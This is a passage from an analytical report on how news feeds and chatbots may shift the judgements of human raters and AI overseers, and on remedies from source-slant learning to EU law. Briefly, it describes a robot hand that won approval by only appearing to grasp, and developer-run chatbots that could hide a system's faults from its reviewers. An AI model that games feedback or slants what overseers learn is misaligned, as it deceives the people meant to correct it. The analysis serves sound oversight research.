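The null result from Meta's platforms suggests that b is near zero, at least for people who leave a ranked feed they have long used. If half the exposed raters used a platform with no effect and the other half used one like X, the average b would be 0.06 SD. With 54% of raters exposed and k = 1, the shift would be 0.032 SD, which is smaller than the random error in any group of fewer than about 950 raters.

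Opposing slants reduce the average further. If a share p₁ of raters use sources that push one way and a share p₂ use sources that push the other way equally hard, then

average shift = (p₁ − p₂) × k × b

For k = 1, the average shift is 0.017 SD if 34% of raters are shifted one way and 20% the other, and zero if 27% are shifted each way. But each exposed rater's judgement still moves by 0.12 SD, which could matter where one person decides. The developer would notice little extra disagreement, because the spread of ratings would grow by only about 0.4%.

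It is unclear how much cancelling happens in practice. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm mostly promoted activists from each user's own political side, which would push Democrats and Republicans apart and leave the average nearly unchanged. But part of the slant would not cancel, because the algorithm also raised the conservative share of political posts for both groups, from 5.4% to 9.3% among Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and Independents.

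Both k and the margin depend on the kind of question. If a rater can run a program and see whether it passes its tests, the result decides her rating and k is close to 0. Even if k were 1, raters who get a choice right 99% of the time would still get it right 98.6% of the time. A rater who has two minutes for a legal question may go by her impression, even if the answer could in principle be checked. On contested value questions, such as whether a reply about immigration is fair, there is nothing to check, margins are often small, and the news has probably covered the subject. A k near 1 is most plausible for these questions.

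### Comparison with ordinary disagreement

Raters disagree with each other far more than a shift of 0.12 SD would cause. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts with at least a master's degree compare pairs of AI-written research reports. Each of the 5,651 pairs went to three of the experts. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The researchers kept only the two best reports for each question, so the choices were harder than usual.

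If all the pairs were equally close, this level of agreement would mean that about 83% of experts preferred the same report in each pair. A shift of 0.12 SD against that report would reduce that share to 79.5%. This would change about 3 choices in 100, whereas two experts disagree on 29 pairs in 100.

The experts' agreement also varied by subject. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. The experts agreed more on subjects with more checkable answers, but even there they were far from unanimous.

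Individual raters are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. When they had originally called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). These samples are small, but lower consistency on close calls is expected. On 100-point scales, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same person's scores for closely similar items differed by an average of 16 points in one dataset and 24 in another, compared with a shift of 2.4 points in the harm-rating example.

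Media influence of this size would therefore be nearly undetectable in any one person's ratings. It would also leave the signal in the data largely intact. Wu had to reverse at least a sixth of the labels to halve the gap between reward scores, and a shift of 0.12 SD changes far fewer than that.

Averaging the experts' judgements would still not remove the shift, and the usual quality checks would not detect it. Suppose the shift made experts less likely to choose the preferred report in half the pairs and more likely to choose it in the other half. Agreement between two experts would fall to about 67% in the first half and rise to 75% in the second, so the overall rate would stay at 71.4%. A developer who monitored the overall rate would see no change, even though all the experts had shifted in the same direction.

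### Where the shift is negligible, material or unknown

The shift is negligible on any of the assumptions above for sums, code that either runs or crashes, and answers of plainly different quality. When a developer relies on a few dozen raters, it is also negligible compared with their random error, which is larger than 0.12 SD. A small committee is a partial exception. If nine officials were each equally likely to vote for or against a rule, a shared shift of 0.12 SD in favour would raise its chance of passing from 50% to about 62%.

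The shift could matter when a developer collects many close comparisons on value-laden subjects from raters who share a feed. The raters might judge, for example, whether replies about policing are balanced or whether advice to a teenager is too permissive. Training on these comparisons could then strengthen a preference of a few percentage points. The shift could also matter in votes on AI policy if opinion is evenly divided. With 54% of voters exposed and full carry-over, an even split would become 52.6% to 47.4%. With k = 0.3, it would become 50.8% to 49.2%, which would decide only a very close vote.

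The size of the shift is unknown for judgements about AI systems themselves. The value of b comes from party politics, and news or search results about AI could have a larger effect on people who have not yet made up their minds. Epstein and Li found a 13-point shift in views of AI, which equals about 0.33 SD in the choice model, but they used extreme search rankings and people without strong beliefs. No comparable figure exists for safety reviewers or regulators who learn about a system's failures from a feed or chatbot run by the same company. Their p could be close to 1 within a single office, and k could be high because the information bears directly on the decision.

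## Evidence on ways to keep overseers' judgement independent

Overseers might correct for slanted information themselves, designers might correct the ratings, and employers or regulators might change what overseers read. Researchers have tested parts of each approach, mostly on members of the public.

### Learning a source's slant

A reader who knows a source's slant can allow for it. For example, praise for a Democrat is stronger evidence when it comes from a Republican newspaper than from a Democratic one. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) tested how well people learn a slant that nobody has described to them. Participants imagined living on an alien planet where, in each round, either a blue or a green policy was better. A news station showed how many of its five experts endorsed the blue policy, and participants said how sure they were about which policy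 was better.

They dealt with four stations in turn. One was usually right, one was random and one was usually wrong. The experts at the fourth were slanted towards blue, and each endorsed it 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was better. The table shows the probability that someone who knows how the station works should assign, by Bayes' rule, to blue being the better policy.

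| Experts endorsing blue | Station that is usually right | Station slanted towards blue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 99.6% | 95% |
| 4 of 5 | 96% | 68% |
| 3 of 5 | 75% | 19% |
| 2 of 5 | 25% | 3% |

Three endorsements from five experts on the first station are good evidence for blue. The same result on the slanted station is evidence for green, because its experts would normally give a good blue policy more than three endorsements.

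In the first experiment, 123 US adults found out after every round which policy was better. After 28 rounds with each station, they relied on the one that was usually right, gave little weight to the random one and treated endorsements from the one that was usually wrong as evidence for the other policy. They only partly corrected for the slanted station's bias. When three of its experts endorsed blue, participants on average put the chance that blue was better at about 50%, although the right answer was 19%. Most individuals' answers showed no clear correction.

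In the second experiment, 111 people never found out the truth. Instead, they saw the verdicts of a second panel of five experts, each of whom they knew to be right 75% of the time. A majority of such a panel is right about 90% of the time, so an ideal learner would have done almost as well as in the first experiment. Participants still learned in a broadly Bayesian way which stations were useful, though less well than before, but they did not detectably correct for the slant. In both experiments, participants tended to assume at the start that a station was helpful, and they rated the slanted station as more trustworthy than the random one.

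Many overseers get worse feedback than this. An official who reads AI summaries of reports about a medical chatbot seldom learns what the summaries left out and may never find out whether her decision was right. The second panel in the experiment was independent, but her other sources may share the summaries' slant, and if they all did, comparing them would reveal no disagreement. A programmer who can run the code she reviews gets feedback closer to that in the first experiment.

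The task was artificial, so people may allow for bias better or worse in real life. Participants had no loyalty to the imaginary news stations, and people may find it harder to accept that a source they are loyal to is slanted. But readers have years to get to know a newspaper, and they hear other people criticise it. Schulz and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people did allow for bias in the news. An employer could also improve the feedback by sometimes giving an official the full reports after she has formed a view from the summary, so that she can see what it omitted.

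### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Designers could instead leave overseers' beliefs as they are and account for them when interpreting feedback. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding the ball. Ordinary training then rewards putting the hand in front of the ball. A designer who knew that these people believed they were seeing a grasp could treat their approval as approval of grasping.

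Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn this idea into a theory. They assume that a person values an output by its features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw:

true value = sum over features of (strength in the output × value of the feature)

feedback = sum over features of (strength the person believes it has × value of the feature)

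Suppose a reviewer values working code at +2 and a security flaw at −5, but gives a working program 2 points because she missed its flaw. A designer who ignores her beliefs would conclude that she does not mind flaws. A designer who knows she missed the flaw would learn that she values working code at +2, but nothing about how she values flaws.

If she never notices a flaw in any program, her feedback fits every possible value for flaws, including a positive one. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity and write it as

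ambiguity = Λ(ker E ∩ V)

V is the set of feature values that the designer considers possible. E turns feature values into feedback, and ker E contains the changes in those values that leave all the feedback the same. Λ turns these changes into differences in the true value of outputs. If these differences are all zero, the designer can work out what the reviewer wants.

One more program can remove the ambiguity in this example. Suppose the reviewer gives −3 to a working program whose flaw she does notice. Since working code is worth 2, the flaw must be worth −5. The designer can now correct the reviewer's first score from 2 to −3, even though the reviewer never changed her mind about that program. This requires the reviewer to spot some flaws, but not all of them.

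In practice, designers do not know exactly which features a reviewer has in mind, so Lang and Forré propose belief model covering. A designer's model covers the reviewer's if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that hers allows. For example, she may think only of "security flaws", while the designer's model tracks unchecked input, exposed passwords and hundreds of other details. The designer's model covers hers if her idea of a flaw is a weighted sum of these details, both in real programs and in what she believes about them. A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the reviewer's. If it leaves none, it gives the right answer even though the designer never learns the reviewer's concepts.

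Lang and Forré suggest building such a model using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. To imitate a reviewer's blind spots, designers could prompt the large model to think like a typical evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. Lang and Forré call this part of the proposal speculative and have not tested it. The theory also assumes exact knowledge of a covering model and values that add up.

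Information diets create two difficulties for this method. First, if no reviewer has heard of a certain kind of flaw, none will spot it, and hiring more people with the same diet does not resolve the ambiguity. Second, the theory assumes that a person's values are fixed, so if a month of news makes privacy more salient to a reviewer, the method records her greater concern as what she wants. The method also risks circularity, because an AI model that imitates reviewers' beliefs may have the same slant as the system they are judging.

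### Putting part of a rater panel on a different diet

A developer could measure contamination without modelling anyone's beliefs, by turning the missing experiment on raters into a routine check. It would randomly assign some of its raters to a comparison diet for several weeks, while the rest carried on as usual. Both groups would then score the same answers:

estimated contamination = average score on usual diets − average score on the comparison diet

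Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody has measured. The difference between the groups directly measures the average shift that the earlier estimate gave indirectly.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 raters whose harm scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and it puts 200 of them on the comparison diet. Those 200 raters' scores average 59.6, and the other 1,800 raters' scores average 62.0. The estimated contamination is 2.4 points, but its standard error is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/1,800), or about 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 5.3.

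Subtracting 2.4 from 62.0 gives 59.6, the average of the 200, so this correction amounts to discarding the other 1,800 ratings. If the contamination really is 2.4 points, the correction reduces the typical error from about 2.4 points to 1.4. If the contamination is only 0.7 points, the correction raises the typical error from about 0.8 points to 1.4. A panel of this size is therefore more useful for detecting large shifts than for correcting small ones.

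The cost need not be prohibitive. The experiment on video creators offered each participant up to $180 in quiz rewards over about four months. At that rate, incentives would cost at most $36,000 for 200 raters and $180,000 for 1,000, excluding the cost of administration and of checking what people read.

Compliance is a harder problem. If only 60% of the 200 raters follow the new information diet, a true effect of 2.4 points shows up as a difference of about 1.4. Dividing by 0.6 estimates the effect on those who complied, provided that the assignment did not affect the others, but it also raises the typical error from 1.5 points to 2.5. Raters' own reports of what they read are unreliable. Software can record their reading, but it is intrusive, and raters who accept it may differ from those who refuse.

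No comparison diet is neutral, and even raters who avoid the news may miss reports of real failures. Using several comparison diets would help. If raters on a newspaper, a public broadcaster and a chronological feed all give scores about 3 points lower than raters on their usual diets, the usual diets probably explain the difference. If the newspaper group gives a score of 58 and the broadcaster group 66, there is no single correction, and the developer would have to say which diet it prefers and why. This comparison would not reveal errors common to all the diets.

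A panel of long-standing users could show little contamination even if their feeds had changed their views years ago, because leaving X's ranked feed did not clearly reverse its effects. Also, a developer that pays raters to read news it has chosen becomes another curator with an interest in their verdict, so it would be better for an outside body to choose the news.

### Feeds that users specify and curators that compete

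Overseers could write the rules for their own feeds, as Bluesky users already can. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds there, some with tens of thousands of users.

Popowski and colleagues argue that people find it hard to say what they want from a feed. Someone who asks for "important news" may not have considered whether she also wants opinion pieces. The researchers built an AI interviewer that asks what the feed is for, which topics belong in it and what makes a post useful or unwelcome. A language model then selects and ranks Bluesky posts using the resulting description.

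In a test with 400 people, all participants first described their ideal feed on their own. Some then had the interview, while a control group revised their descriptions alone with similar written guidance. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one based on their first description, 29% preferred the old one and 23% were neutral. In the control group, preferences were almost evenly split. The interview therefore helped people get a feed they liked, without noticeably more effort or frustration.

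The experiment did not test whether these feeds made anyone's judgement more accurate or independent, and people can like a feed that informs them poorly. An overseer could ask for criticism of the systems she reviews, or for posts that agree with her opinions. The interviewer also suggests options, so it may influence what she asks for. If a team uses the same interviewer and ranking model, their feeds could share a slant even though each person wrote her own rules.

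Competition between curators reduces shared error more directly. Suppose each curator shifts its users' judgements by 0.12 SD, in a direction unrelated to the others'. If raters are split equally among m curators, the panel's average is typically off by 0.12/√m, or 0.06 SD with four curators. The benefit is smaller if one curator dominates. When 70% of raters use one curator and 10% use each of three others, the typical error is about 0.09 SD.

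The benefit of competition among curators also shrinks if they resemble each other. Four feeds that rank posts with the same language model may be little better than one, and audits have found several companies' chatbots citing the same partisan websites. An employer who wants variety would have to check which models and sources the products use. Even then, competition would do little to protect a decision made by a single official.

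### AI that makes beliefs more accurate

Curation can also help oversight. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, ran an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. In each of three rounds, participants went through these steps:

1. They rated how far they believed a statement about a subject such as immigration or inflation, on a five-point scale, and gave a reason.
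2. They saw three responses and could change their rating. In the control group, all three came from other participants. In the other group, one came from a chatbot that drew on news articles and adapted its argument to the reader's preferred news sources and style of reasoning.
3. They chose three of six accounts to follow. In the chatbot group, the chatbot was one of the six.

On average, ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth in the chatbot group and 0.10 points in the control group. The difference of 0.25 points is about half the typical spread of these changes between people. This difference appeared for both true and false statements and across demographic groups.

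The chatbot also affected whom people listened to. About 70% followed it at least once, and over half of those followed it in every round. People in the chatbot group also chose more accurate human accounts, which averaged 1.55 on a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4, compared with 2.02 in the control group. The researchers calculated these averages after removing the most accurate account from each person's choices. An algorithm also changed which accounts people followed on X, but the change in the chatbot study favoured accuracy.

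The researchers gave the chatbot the correct answer to every statement, so the experiment shows that AI can persuade people of the truth, but not that AI can find it. The experiment also can't show whether personalisation mattered, because nobody saw an equally accurate chatbot that wasn't personalised. Proma and colleagues warn that a similar chatbot with malicious instructions could spread false beliefs.

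For overseers, much depends on who decides which answers are correct. A chatbot that reliably corrects false beliefs about inflation could make a panel of officials more accurate, even though their judgements would no longer be independent of it. The same method is riskier for questions about the chatbot's own faults, because its developer would be deciding which statements are true.

### Deliberation with balanced briefings

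Citizens' deliberation replaces some of the information people usually get with material that people on several sides have checked. In the best-known American example, *America in One Room*, James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 registered voters together in Texas for a long weekend in 2019. Participants received briefings with arguments for and against each proposal, discussed the proposals in small groups with moderators, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. Afterwards, Republicans and Democrats were closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most, while a control group changed much less.

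This is evidence that a few days of balanced information and discussion can change policy opinions. It doesn't show how much the briefings contributed, because participants also met people from the other party and spent days thinking about the issues. Their views could also have moved closer together without becoming more accurate or less dependent on the media.

A regulator could use the same format before a decision about a medical chatbot. Doctors, patients, the developer and its critics would each check the briefing, and participants could question all of them. This should make it harder for one curator to hide a fault. But everyone would rely on the same briefing, so they would share any error that all its authors missed. The format is also far too slow for raters who compare hundreds of answers a week. They could perhaps use it to settle disputed instructions, such as what counts as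 a harmful answer.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers how a reviewer relates to the AI system she oversees, including the risk of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this unusual reference to a psychological bias. The Act requires providers, who develop the system, to enable awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers, such as hospitals, as asymmetric.

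Awareness of bias may not be enough to keep overseers' judgement independent, since telling people about a writing assistant's bias did not reduce its effect on their attitudes. Article 14 requires more than awareness for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This protects against one person's mistake, but not against an error both people learned from the same source.

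None of these duties applies yet, because the high-risk rules take effect only in December 2027 and August 2028. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official record of the law that postponed them, gives 8 July 2026 as the date of signature, but the European Parliament's timeline dates the law to 29 May. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

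Even then, these rules will not cover many paid raters. The AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Raters who compare answers to train an unreleased chatbot are normally part of that development.

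The Digital Services Act already regulates feeds. Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that is not based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. The first platforms have had to comply since August 2023. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explains that Article 27 also requires platforms that offer such options to let users switch between them easily at any time.

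Platforms may still steer people towards the profiled feed. The joint board of European data protection authorities, EDPB (2025), says in its guidelines that platforms should present the profiled and non-profiled options equally and not nudge users towards profiling. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi (2026) filed a complaint alleging that YouTube makes the non-profiled feed counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

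A feed without profiling may not be balanced or even chronological. A platform could comply by showing everyone the most popular posts in their country. This might make shared error worse in a panel of overseers, because personalised feeds at least show different people different things.

Neither law addresses what overseers read outside the task. A hospital could train its radiologists to recognise automation bias, and the social media platforms they use could all offer a feed without profiling. The radiologists could still learn about their diagnostic software's failures mainly from a chatbot made by the software's developer.
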